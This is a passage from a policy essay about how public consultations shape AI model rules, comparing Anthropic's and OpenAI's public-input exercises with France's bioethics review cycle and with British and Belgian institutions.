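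The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model followed those principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test AI constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

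The researchers were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. On the median statement, roughly seven participants agreed for every one who disagreed. But few people would vote against an AI that is respectful or truthful. The researchers acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, which OpenAI's later exercise tested more directly.

### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

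OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before it published its February 2025 Model Spec, and used some early findings in that version. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

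OpenAI showed each participant five to twenty requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer, without being asked to read the Spec. This task is more demanding than voting on general statements. Someone who readily agrees that an AI should be unbiased may find, when comparing four answers about an election, that they prefer the one that favours their side.

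To compare these judgements with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree about 50% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

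The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have interpreted it differently. OpenAI had also trained this model on human preference data, so the model may have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them, regardless of what the Spec required. This would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

OpenAI used both a model and a researcher to look for possible changes to the Spec. The model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. The researcher read participants' explanations and drafted changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want models to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read everything with many more participants.

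OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content written for a broad audience, declined to let models tailor political content to particular people on request, and postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for adults.

There was a serious argument for refusing tailored political content. A participant judging one persuasive message sees a user getting the help they asked for, but a campaign could use the same permission to send millions of messages, each adapted to its reader's weaknesses. OpenAI said its study recorded preferences about individual answers and could not capture such wider effects. Participants also judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. A longer process could have put these concerns to participants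 and asked them to rank the answers again.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher levels of authority. This is understandable for rules against catastrophic harm, but it gives the public the most influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least over rules that nobody can switch off.

OpenAI did not show participants the final wording, so it could not confirm that it had understood them. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, which it published sixteen days later.

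OpenAI has since released CoVal, a data set of criteria that members of the public wrote for judging a model's answers. OpenAI warns that different questions, participants or methods of combining their views would have produced different criteria and scores. It offers CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing model behavior, so it is not a new public vote on the Model Spec. Otherwise, in 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft mainly published a text and invited comments.

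### Forums that brief people first

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave participants a chance to talk to one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has a method for this called the deliberative poll. Organisers recruit a sample of the population, survey them, and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the subject in small groups, question experts with different views, and take the survey again.

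Meta, the owner of Facebook, held such a forum on generative AI with the Stanford lab in 2023. It involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Favourable views of AI grew during the forum, and by the end a majority in each country thought AI was having a positive effect. Majorities also accepted chatbots that resemble humans or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users are told. A condition like this helps people writing rules because it specifies what a company must do to make a disputed practice acceptable.

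A change of opinion during a forum is easier to interpret if a similar group answers both questionnaires without attending. Suppose support for human-like chatbots rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 43% in the comparison group. The forum then probably accounts for about nine of the twelve points, and news or chance for the other three. The result still depends on what participants read and heard. Meta sells the kind of product they were discussing, so a sceptic would want to know who approved the briefing material and chose the experts.

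Briefing participants still has a clear advantage when a rule has drawbacks that aren't obvious. The participants in OpenAI's study could have considered mass political persuasion if someone had explained it to them.

### What France heard about AI in 2026

Digital technology and AI in health was one of the ten themes of the États généraux. The regional forums held 30 meetings on it, with 2,151 participants. The CCNE held 22 hearings, half with associations and philosophical or religious movements and half with learned societies and institutions. The citizen panel did not deal with AI.

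Participants in the regional meetings generally welcomed AI in health. They expected faster and more accurate diagnosis, and some thought AI would correct for doctors' tiredness or prejudice. Almost all of them supported it only on condition that a human keep strict control of medical decisions and that AI not replace health workers. Some feared that governments would use AI to hide staff shortages.

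The most widely shared worry was that care would become impersonal. People were more comfortable with AI helping to run the health system than with AI in medical consultations. They had strong reservations about chatbots for mental health, and secondary school pupils who had used such chatbots were especially critical. These pupils thought a chatbot could make someone feel safe and supported while deepening their distress.

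Participants also worried about hacking, commercial use of their medical data and dependence on foreign companies. Some hoped that AI and digital tools would reduce health inequalities, but most expected the opposite. Associations told the CCNE that about 16 million people in France have difficulty using digital tools for their health care, such as online appointment booking. Some participants wanted rapid adoption, while others wanted strict rules to come first.

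The demand for human control would be hard to turn into a rule on its own. In a hospital that uses AI to look for breast cancer, a radiologist could examine every scan, only the scans that the software marks as suspicious, or only those of patients who ask for a second opinion. The hospital could call each of these human control, but they require very different amounts of a radiologist's time and carry different risks of missing a cancer. The meetings did not settle which one people wanted. The CCNE asks whether human control is realistic when the technology changes so quickly.

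Many participants asked more specifically that patients give explicit consent before a doctor uses AI in their care. A legislator could turn that into a rule after deciding what should happen in an emergency and whether software that only sorts appointments should require consent.

The most detailed proposals came from organisations at the hearings. One institution wanted patients to have the right to a decision made without AI when their situation justifies it. Several associations reported that patients were receiving scan or test results that no health professional had checked. A learned society wanted to allow only dermatologists and the centres where they work to buy AI systems that map patients' skin, and to require training for other professionals who use screening tools. That proposal may protect patients from unnecessary surgery, but it would also protect dermatologists from competition.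 Rule-writers who rely on the most detailed proposals will therefore tend to hear more from professions and associations than from the public.

Some participants wanted doctors always to tell patients when they use AI. Since the 2021 bioethics law, the public health code has already required this when a medical device uses algorithmic processing for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Either participants did not know about the rule, or doctors were not following it consistently, or participants wanted it to cover more than medical devices. It is unclear from the CCNE's summary which explanation is right, and each would call for a different response.

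The CCNE found that the lessons of the 2026 consultation were largely comparable to those of 2018, although chatbots such as ChatGPT had appeared since. This suggests that people's broad principles are fairly stable. The main additions were about new uses, such as talking to a chatbot about depression.

France also has separate bodies for digital ethics. In 2017 the CNIL, its data protection authority, led a national debate on algorithms that included about 45 events and 3,000 participants and ended in a report. The CCNE set up a pilot committee on digital ethics in 2020. A decree of May 2024 turned it into a national committee, the CCNEN, which did not start work until September 2025. The CCNEN shares offices with the CCNE, and they work together on AI in health. The CCNEN organised several debates for the États généraux. At two hearings, it argued that doctors must remain in charge of the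 technology and that the law should clarify who is responsible when developers and doctors both play a part.

The duty to hold États généraux before a reform does not cover AI outside health. The 2026 consultation is therefore of little help in deciding how a general chatbot should discuss politics, or whether it may pretend to be human.

### From three opinions to one instruction

However organisers collect opinions, somebody then has to turn them into a rule. Suppose a company wants a single instruction for health questions and starts with three statements that Huang and colleagues put to their participants: the AI should be as helpful as possible, it should not act as if it is giving official professional advice, and it should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid.

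A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot should answer if it is to be as helpful as possible, but perhaps it should refer him to a doctor if it is to avoid acting like one. It would need to know which tablets he takes to be very confident.

The votes in the table are invented. They come from 1,000 people, of whom 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B.

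| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful as possible | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Do not act as an official adviser | 90% | 60% | 78% | 0.54 |
| Inform only when very confident | 80% | 95% | 86% | 0.76 |

Under majority rule, the company keeps all three statements. With the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, it drops the one about official advice, although 78% of participants support it. The company therefore first uses its discretion when it chooses how to count the votes, before anyone drafts the rule.

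The remaining two statements still conflict. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to training. The helpfulness principle would favour a full answer about ibuprofen and the confidence principle a cautious one, so the trained model would end up with a compromise that nobody had chosen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

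A person drafting a single instruction could resolve the conflict in at least two ways:

- Answer health questions fully, explain any uncertainty, and recommend a pharmacist or doctor if the answer depends on the person's treatment.
- Give health information only when you are highly confident, and otherwise refer the person to a pharmacist or doctor.

Under the first instruction, the chatbot would explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and may harm the kidneys when taken with some common tablets, and would advise the man to ask a pharmacist before taking it. Under the second, it might only tell him to ask a pharmacist. Both instructions are compatible with the votes, but the man learns much more from the first.

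Merging similar statements also involves discretion. Huang and colleagues combined three statements: that an AI should always identify itself as an AI immediately, that it should address itself as an AI and never deceive, and that it should always know it is an AI. The merged version requires immediate identification, but someone who voted only for the third statement might have been happy with a chatbot that admits to being an AI when asked, which is closer to Anthropic's current rule.

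The company could ask participants to vote on finished drafts, but even this may not produce a clear winner. Suppose the choice is between a full answer, an answer with warnings and a simple referral. A third of participants prefer them in that order. Another third prefer warnings, then referral, then a full answer. The last third prefer referral, then a full answer, then warnings, perhaps because they find half-answers confusing. Two thirds prefer a full answer to warnings, two thirds prefer warnings to referral, and two thirds prefer referral to a full answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. If the organisers put two options to a vote and then put the winner against the third, they can determine the result by choosing which pair goes first.

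Finally, the company has to decide how binding the instruction is, which none of the three statements covers. If users can switch it off, a nurse can ask for complete answers without warnings, but so can someone about to take a dangerous dose.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a different division of work, in which the public sets the objectives and experts write the rules for achieving them. In the ibuprofen case, citizens might decide that people should get useful health information without false reassurance, and pharmacists would work out what a chatbot should ask before answering. The technical choices would then be made by people who understand them. But pharmacists have their own interests and habits, so the public would still need to check whether the result matched its objective.

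A sensible final step would be to show participants the draft instruction with several answers that follow it, and ask whether this is what they meant. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of a model's behaviour, and OpenAI lists the lack of such a check as a limitation of its study. The check would probably cost little compared with training a model.

### Which exercises had an effect

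| Exercise | Repeated? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Not in the same form | A research model; one principle later added to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's public input, 2025 | Yes, after earlier pilot studies | Changes to the Model Spec; a public data set |
| Meta's forum with Stanford, 2023 | Yes, with later forums | Published findings |
| CNIL debate on algorithms, 2017 | Not in the same form | A report |
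| AI at the États généraux, 2026 | Yes, after 2018 | A synthesis, then the CCNE's opinion |

Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's principles for research. However, Anthropic added one of those principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3, released in March 2024. This is the clearest case of a public exercise changing the training of a widely used model, though the change was small. Anthropic does not appear to have held another public vote when it replaced the whole constitution in January 2026.

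OpenAI has the strongest record of the companies because it has repeated its exercise and changed its written rules. In March 2026 it wrote that many changes to the Spec since 2024 had come from public feedback, including efforts to gather "democratic inputs". But it did not list those changes there, and it has not published a test that isolates their effect on its models. A participant from 2025 could find the revised rule on political content but could not easily tell whether it has changed ChatGPT's answers.

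The Stanford lab has also repeated its forums. In 2025 it announced one on AI agents with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Joint support makes it harder for any company to dismiss the findings as a rival's project, but none of them has to adopt the results.

The French cycle is the only one of these exercises that leads to legislation. The law that followed the 2018 consultation requires doctors to tell patients about AI in medical devices, though there is no proof that the consultation caused this requirement.

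## Can a review every few years keep pace with AI?

A review every few years is too slow for the technical details of AI rules, though it may be fast enough for the principles behind them. France has already tested this on a small scale. Its 2021 bioethics law was the country's first to cover artificial intelligence, and five years later OPECST examined how that part had aged.

### What the 2021 law foresaw

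Article 17, as printed in the Journal officiel, covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from very large amounts of data. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure the patient knows about it and about any interpretation it produces. The other professionals concerned must also know about it and have access to the data and the results. The designers must make sure users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works. The health minister decides by order which kinds of device the article covers and how professionals may use them, after consulting the CNIL and the authority that assesses treatments.

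Suppose a radiologist uses such software to look for tumours. She must tell her patient that she used it, and the patient's surgeon must be able to see what the software found. But article 17 doesn't require her to examine the scan herself, or anyone to check whether the software still works well a year later. If the patient then asks a general chatbot about the scan, the article doesn't apply, because no professional chose the chatbot and it is not normally a medical device.

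Participants in the États généraux of 2026 were still asking doctors to tell patients about AI, a concern lawmakers had anticipated. But lawmakers had not foreseen how many patients would consult AI on their own.

Leseul and colleagues concluded in OPECST's evaluation that the 2021 law had barely begun to consider AI. They pointed out that the EU adopted a much broader regulation, the AI Act, in 2024. The act requires good data, cybersecurity, human control and continuous monitoring in real use for systems that could significantly affect health.

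The EU also took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. After a postponement in 2026, the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices will apply only from August 2028, seven years after France introduced its narrow duty to inform patients.

Lack of attention limited article 17 as much as bad timing did. In September 2018 the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, told deputies that a digital revolution in health was imminent, and that he thought it had probably received too little attention because everyone was watching assisted reproduction and the end of life (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du Pr Jean-François Delfraissy, président du comité consultatif national d’éthique*, 2018). A year later, deputies held a hearing on AI with a computer scientist, a doctor and the founder of an AI ethics initiative (Assemblée nationale, 2019). Yet they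 tabled only eleven amendments to the AI article, four of them inadmissible, and none passed. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l’IA* reports that the examination went almost unnoticed. The subject had reached Parliament in time, and more frequent reviews would not have helped much if reproduction had dominated each one.

### How long a question waits

In a simple model, reviews begin every T years and each takes L years to produce a law. A question that arises at a random moment waits an average of T/2 years for the next review to begin and another L years for the law, for a total of T/2 + L years. The longest wait is T + L years, for a question that arises just after a review has begun.

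The États généraux opened in January 2018 and again in January 2026, so T is 8 years. The law that followed the 2018 consultation came 43 months after it opened, so L is about 3.6 years. The table compares this cycle with three hypothetical ones.

| Cycle | T (years) | L (years) | Average wait (years) | Longest wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cycle since 2018 | 8 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
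| Consultation every five years, same process | 5 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Consultation every eight years, process twice as fast | 8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Yearly review lasting six months | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Shortening the review process by a year resolves every question a year sooner, while shortening the interval between reviews by a year resolves questions only six months sooner on average. Debates about how often to review a law can therefore distract from the more useful question of why each review takes so long.

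OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began asking it about their health. The next États généraux opened a little over three years later. If Parliament passes a law by August 2028, any rule it makes on such chatbots will come within five years and eight months of the release, a shorter delay than the French average.

The actual wait can be shorter than in the model. Parliament can amend a bill to cover questions that arise during the process, as EU lawmakers did when they added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. It can also pass an interim change. But the wait can also be longer, because a review may end without settling a question, leaving it for another full cycle. The CCNE supported preconception testing for everyone in 2018, but Parliament did not allow it, and the committee was still discussing it in 2026.

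AI is changing much faster than any of these cycles. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Those thirteen months are about a seventh of the average wait in the French cycle and slightly longer than the average wait under a yearly review. Even with yearly reviews, someone could have raised a question about agents when they failed at nearly every project and had no answer until they succeeded at about two in five.

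The harm from waiting also depends on how many people the gap affects and whether anyone checks each use. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes of OPECST's June 2026 meeting, the Agence de la biomédecine has authorised 33 embryo research projects since 2004. The agency examines each project before it starts, so an outdated statute does limited damage. An AI company can release a model to millions of people in a day, and no agency examines each conversation.

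### The argument from speed

The argument that periodic review is too slow for AI has four premises:

1. The abilities of AI systems change greatly within a year.
2. Rules go out of date as quickly as abilities change.
3. Rules can change only at a scheduled review.
4. The wait for a scheduled review is much longer than a year.

If all four are true, AI systems will operate under outdated rules most of the time.

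AI abilities almost certainly change greatly within a year. The wait between French reviews is much too long for that pace, though a yearly review might roughly keep up. Rules can also change between scheduled reviews. In 2013, France changed its rules on embryo research between revisions, and the EU amended the AI Act three years before its first general review. But no citizen panel considered either change. A system that relies on interim changes for speed will tend to leave the public out of decisions on the fastest-changing questions.

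The argument therefore depends mainly on whether rules become outdated as fast as abilities advance. The CCNE seems to suggest that they do, writing in its 2026 synthesis that AI and other advances have changed what medicine can do at an unprecedented speed and have moved the boundary between what is possible and what is legitimate. Yet the committee found the lessons of the 2018 and 2026 consultations largely comparable.

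This is weak evidence that values change more slowly than technology. Most participants in both years chose to attend, and the broad demand for human control could hide large changes in what people accept in particular cases. Someone who wanted a doctor in charge in 2018 may have meant that the doctor should read every scan, and may now be content if the doctor reads only the doubtful ones.

New abilities can also bring old values into conflict. The chatbots of 2023 could not report a crime, but an agent with access to email can. People already valued both privacy and crime prevention, but nobody had needed to decide which should prevail when an AI agent finds evidence of fraud in its user's files.

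Whether the argument from speed succeeds depends on the kind of rule. Principles, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine, seem to last for many years. Delfraissy made a similar point in June 2026, when he told deputies that the first bioethics law could not have dealt with AI or transplants from animals, but that he still considered values such as dignity essential (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy, président du Comité consultatif national d’éthique*, 2026). He did not assume that these values were untouchable, but nothing suggests that they need re-examining every year.

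Rules of behaviour apply a principle to a type of situation, for example by specifying when an agent must ask a person before acting. They become outdated faster than principles because the situations change. OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025 and revised its guidance on agents' side effects thirteen months later.

Technical thresholds can go out of date even faster. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations as Kaplan does, its definition missed some of the most capable models within eleven months of taking effect. This happened because companies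 found ways to get more from the same computing power, not because values changed.

The speed of AI development is therefore a strong reason to revise thresholds often, and a fairly strong one for rules of behaviour, but it gives little reason to reopen every principle each year.

### What frequent revision costs

Frequent revision leaves less time to learn from each version of a rule. If France held a consultation every five years and still took 3.6 years to pass a law, only 1.4 years would separate one law from the next consultation. Ministries might spend much of that time writing the decrees that put the law into practice, so participants would be debating a law that had barely taken effect. Hospitals and companies would also have less reason to invest in following a rule that might soon change.

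Consulting people takes a lot of their time. Besides its regional events, the 2026 consultation involved 118 hearings and scientific seminars with more than 1,000 experts, according to the CCNE. A large company could prepare for a consultation of that size every year, but a patients' association run by volunteers could not.

Some questions also need more thought than a short review allows. Delfraissy told deputies in 2018 that the CCNE had worked for more than three and a half years on its 2017 opinion on assisted reproduction. It then had only three months, including eleven half-days of meetings of the full committee, to prepare its wider advice for the 2021 law, a pace he described as hellish. The committee covered many subjects in that time, but it could draw on years of earlier work for the most contested one, assisted reproduction.

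Frequent reviews also help lobbyists. Suppose a company wants to remove a safeguard and has a 5% chance of success at each review. Over eight years, its chance of success is 5% with a single review but about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) with yearly reviews, if the outcomes are independent and nobody restores the safeguard. Campaigners for stronger protection get the same extra chances, but only if they have the resources to take part each time.

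When a company changes how its AI models should behave, it also has to retrain them. Training a model to be less flattering, for example, might make it colder towards people in distress, so the company has to test the new model against the old rules as well as the new rule. Customers may keep using earlier models. If a company revises a rule and releases a model every year, and each model stays in use for two years, two versions of the rule will always be in use.

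These costs fall mainly on full revisions. Updating a threshold or a list of devices requires much less public debate, and often no retraining.

### The French debate on the interval

The CCNE has supported periodic revision since 2008, with reservations. In Opinion 105 that year, it said that a review should encourage the whole of society to reflect, and that lawmakers needed enough time to assess the effects of the previous law. In September 2018, it proposed in Opinion 129 that Parliament revise the law every five to seven years, depending on need. According to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Pérenniser la réflexion bioéthique* (2018), this did not rule out a revision within five years.

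By the model above, reviewing the laws every five years instead of seven would shorten the average wait by only one year. The CCNE also wanted to consult citizens earlier, to give itself more time to think before advising. That might improve its advice, but it would lengthen the process unless the debates continued between revisions, as the committee proposed.

The CCNE wanted to keep a general review mainly because it lets people consider connected subjects together and avoid narrow answers that contradict one another. Delfraissy compared the subjects to the pieces of a Meccano set when he presented the opinion to deputies. The CCNE also wanted to protect the law from hasty changes made in a moment of public emotion.

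In June 2026 the deputy Pierre Marle asked Delfraissy whether the bioethics framework was still agile enough for AI and genomics. Delfraissy replied that he had changed his mind about the seven-year law, because the hardest questions cut across subjects. He did not say what he had thought before. He had given a similar reason in 2018, when he was presenting the committee's position, so he may have had doubts of his own at the time or developed them later.

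Another deputy at the hearing, Marie-Charlotte Garin, gave a good example of such a question. France has created national registers so that people conceived with donated eggs or sperm can learn about their origins. DNA tests are now easy to get, AI makes it easier to combine data from different sources, and leaks have exposed the medical data of millions of people. A review that covered only AI or only reproduction might miss the connection between them.

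This is a strong argument for a broad review, but it doesn't show that seven years is the right interval. Parliament could examine all the subjects together every four years, or examine them every seven and correct urgent problems in between.

OPECST's recommendations point towards the second option. Leseul and colleagues evidently don't think one evaluation in seven years is enough, since they want a standing committee within OPECST to follow bioethics and expect their evaluation to need updating before the 2028 revision. They also ask for the methods of testing medical AI to adapt continuously as the technology changes.

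### Triggers, layers and monitoring

Work on adaptive regulation offers ways to respond between full reviews. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed that policymakers decide in advance which signs to watch and how much change should trigger a response. For AI, a trigger might be a serious incident, a model passing a test of a dangerous ability, or a sharp rise in complaints about companion chatbots.

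If a trigger starts a review at once, there is no need to wait for the next scheduled date. In the French case, this would cut the average wait from 7.6 years to 3.6, which would still be far too long for most AI rules. The review process itself would also need to be shorter.

Article 19 of the 2021 bioethics law lets the government respond to evidence of harm without waiting for a new law. The government can ban by decree a technique or device that alters brain activity if it seriously endangers health or is suspected of doing so. It must first consult the authority that assesses treatments, and it follows the same procedure to lift the ban. But the power covers only health risks, and ministers do not have to use it.

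In 2018 the CCNE proposed a weaker system. Scientists and regional ethics forums would alert the committee to new problems, and the committee would tell the authorities when a change in the law was urgent. This would help when experts noticed a problem that politicians had missed, but it would help less when politicians knew about a problem and preferred to leave it alone, because they could ignore the alert.

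Triggers also work better for sudden events than for gradual changes. A data breach can trigger a review, but people may become dependent on chatbots over several years without any incident that would trigger one. Scheduled reviews are useful for these slow changes because they take place even without an incident. Triggers can also lead to overreaction, since a shocking case may start a review just when people are least able to think about it calmly.

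Another remedy is to review different layers of the rules at different intervals. The 2021 law already does this for blood donation. Parliament fixed the principle that selection criteria may not treat donors differently, particularly because of the sex of their partners, unless this is necessary to protect donors or recipients. The health minister sets the criteria by order and must revise them regularly as knowledge, safety measures and health risks change. A better blood test can therefore lead to new criteria without another debate on discrimination. Article 17 similarly leaves the choice of AI devices to the minister.

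A similar division would suit AI rules. It would spare citizens from debating computing thresholds every year and stop a minor technical update from reopening basic protections. But deciding which layer a rule belongs to is difficult. A computing threshold looks technical, but it also determines which companies have to obey the law. If officials can raise it without consulting anyone, they can exempt a company from its duties while leaving the law's principles unchanged.

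Triggers and layers both depend on someone monitoring developments between reviews, and the French record is mixed. The Agence de la biomédecine has a legal duty to follow developments and inform Parliament through OPECST, but OPECST had no timetable for hearing from it. At a hearing in the 2023–24 session, OPECST acknowledged that it had last heard the agency in March 2018, while preparing its evaluation of the previous law. A standing committee could correct this fairly easily by hearing the agency every year.

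Parliament has followed AI more closely outside the bioethics cycle. OPECST published a report on it in late 2024 and held a public hearing in April 2026 (OPECST, *Où va l’IA ?*, 2026). The CCNE and the pilot committee on digital ethics adopted a joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis on 24 November 2022 (CCNE, *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024*). OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later. The opinion may still be sound on diagnosis, but new developments can overtake even careful monitoring between reviews within a week, so one report on a subject is rarely enough.

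Good monitoring also requires deciding in advance what data to collect. Delfraissy complained in 2018 that the head of Switzerland's ethics committee could give yearly figures on the effects of Swiss end-of-life policy, while French researchers had not organised the use of health insurance records to answer such questions. The same problem could arise with AI in hospitals if nobody records when doctors follow or reject an algorithm's advice. The next evaluation would then have to rely on doctors' memories.

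OPECST expects to need an updated evaluation before 2028, and time is already short. The four members who prepared the last one spent more than a year on it. If an update took as long, OPECST would have to begin by the summer of 2027 to finish before Parliament's deadline, and considerably earlier to influence the government's bill.

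## How could a standing review of AI rules be designed?

A standing review of AI rules could copy most of its design from existing institutions. Britain has a regulator that can make decisions between Acts of Parliament, German-speaking Belgium has a permanent citizens' council, and companies and scientific societies revise their own rules and publish their reasons. All three arrangements have existed long enough for their weaknesses to be clear.

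### Britain's fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses and inspects British fertility clinics and embryo research under a 1990 Act. It decides individual cases without going back to Parliament. For instance, it has allowed a London institute to use gene editing in research on human embryos. Ministers can change some of the rules by regulation. In 2008 Parliament allowed for regulations on treatments that help parents avoid passing on serious mitochondrial diseases, and it approved those regulations in 2015. Members could debate one treatment without reopening the whole Act.

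No such power covers the 14-day limit on growing embryos. Parliament would have to amend the Act to change the limit, and it has updated the Act only once, in 2008. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) came three years after the authority first spoke publicly about concrete proposals, and contains fifteen recommendations for reform. In June 2026 a government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that there was no time for a bill in the current session, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

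The HFEA also has no authority over some businesses that Parliament did not foresee in 1990. When the online fertility company Apricity closed, its patients had to take their complaints to trading standards. The HFEA cannot fine clinics either, so it has few options between giving advice and acting against a clinic's licence.

Opinions of the HFEA differ sharply. In the same Lords debate, Ruth Deech, who once chaired it, said other countries had admired and copied it. Robert Winston, a fertility doctor, said specialists abroad laughed at it, and that inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing had changed. Both have a personal stake. The HFEA shows more clearly that a regulator can keep its decisions current only within the categories a legislature has given it. An AI regulator with power over chatbots might have none over agents, so it would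 need a date for reviewing its powers, which the HFEA lacks.

The HFEA wants Parliament to make more use of regulations, with public debate before major scientific changes. It also suggests regular reports to a parliamentary committee, so that nobody can accuse it of "writing its own rules".

### Belgium's citizens' council

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has about 80,000 people and a parliament that legislates on matters such as health and education. In 2019 that parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens who have all sat on an earlier citizens' assembly. The council chooses a topic and convenes a new assembly, drawn by lot from people over sixteen who hold no public office and agree to take part. The parliament must debate the assembly's non-binding recommendations twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026).

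Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German campaign site. They included seven of the fourteen recommendations on care and twenty of the 45 on housing (the housing total comes from Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*). These figures probably overstate the assemblies' influence, because some changes would have happened anyway. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that early recommendations often duplicated existing policy or were too vague to turn into law.

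The follow-up is slower than the rules suggest. A parliamentary committee gave its opinion on the housing recommendations in July 2022, but the public meeting on the results came fifteen months later, although the rules allow at most twelve. For the sixth assembly, on emotional skills in schools, the final vote came in March 2026, sixteen months after the recommendations were tabled, according to *Ausschuss III*, a log of committee business from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. Still, members of these assemblies can return and ask what happened, whereas the French citizen panel had no further role after presenting its opinion.

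The arrangement has also survived a change of government. Velghe and colleagues attribute its survival to the decree that makes it mandatory, and doubt that similar bodies in Brussels and Wallonia are as secure.

### Companies and expert bodies

Experts can revise rules faster than either institution. OpenAI, for example, tightened its rules on training within about three months of its first pause in 2026. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has proposed replacing the 14-day limit with case-by-case oversight, but the British limit is still in the Act.

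Scientists who want to study older embryos gain from a looser limit, just as AI companies may gain from looser safeguards. When experts publish their reasons for a change, outsiders can find the weak ones, though the experts don't have to respond. This method works well for correcting outdated technical guidance, but less well when the people revising the rules profit from the change.

### Who runs the review, and what does it cover?

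This sample design is an illustration, not a published proposal, and combines parts of the British, Belgian and French arrangements. An independent office convenes the review, with its own budget and a reporting date set by law. A parliamentary office would have more authority, but elections could interrupt its work, as they did the French and Canadian reviews. Australia's outside committee reported on time. A company could start sooner, but it would choose who questions it. The main risk for an independent office is that a government that dislikes its work could leave seats empty. Members should therefore stay until their successors arrive, which would also avoid the stoppages that occur each time the CCNE's membership is renewed.

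The designers must also choose which rules to cover, because reviewing every AI rule would exhaust the people involved. The Belgian parliament planned one to three assemblies a year but settled for about one, because its staff and the council could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once. A country with similar capacity could put about five questions to citizens in each parliamentary term. It should reserve these for disputes about values and let the regulator revise technical thresholds more often. A ministry might then label an awkward question technical to keep it from citizens, so the sample design lets a citizens' council return such questions to the citizens' review.

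Majorities may also vote away protections, especially ones they do not need themselves. Most people might accept an AI system that watches welfare claimants for signs of fraud, because few of them would be watched. An advisory assembly cannot repeal anything, and courts can still enforce constitutional rights. Under the sample design, an assembly must also hear from the people a rule protects before it recommends removing the rule, and only a statute can remove it.

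Mistaken restrictions are harder to correct when they also block research, so a statute that protects people should also say what research it allows. A French trial of embryo screening had already recruited 235 couples when it was halted, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes of OPECST's June 2026 meeting.

Whoever sets the questions can determine much of the result. If ministers settle the main point first and consult only on the details, critics are right that the consultation merely lends legitimacy to their decision. The French government had announced its most disputed reform before the 2018 debates began. It is better to let a citizens' council choose its own topics, though politicians may want some control. The Belgian council must now take at least one topic proposed by Parliament's leadership, although the regional broadcaster BRF reports that it can choose from three. This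 seems a fair compromise, because an assembly is most useful to lawmakers who are about to legislate. Before the first session, the convener should also publish a list of the decisions that remain open, and cancel the assembly if there are none.

### Who takes part, who answers and who checks?

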